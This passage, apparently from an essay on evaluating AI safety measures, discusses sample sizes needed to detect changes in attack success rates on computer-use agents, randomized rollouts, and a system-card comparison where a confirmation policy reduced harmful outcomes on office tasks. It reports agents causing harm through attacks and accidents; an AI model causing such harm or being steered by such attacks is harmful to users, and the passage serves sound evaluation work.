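If a feature halved an attack success rate from 4% to 2%, researchers would need about 1,140 independent scenarios for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. Running the same scenarios on both versions could reduce that number, but probably not to the 14 in Anthropic's computer-use test.

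Estimating expected harm would also require data from real use, such as how often people attack and how much harm each success causes. A provider could collect this by giving a new feature to a random half of its customers first. A gradual launch isn't enough if the groups differ to begin with, as when Anthropic's check on edited reasoning started with new accounts, where abuse was most concentrated.

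OpenAI's Astra card contains a nearly fair comparison, although it concerns accidents rather than attacks. OpenAI gave models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy reduced the share of tasks with a harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Most of the benefit measured on Sol therefore did not carry over to the next model, where the reduction was about ten percentage points smaller.
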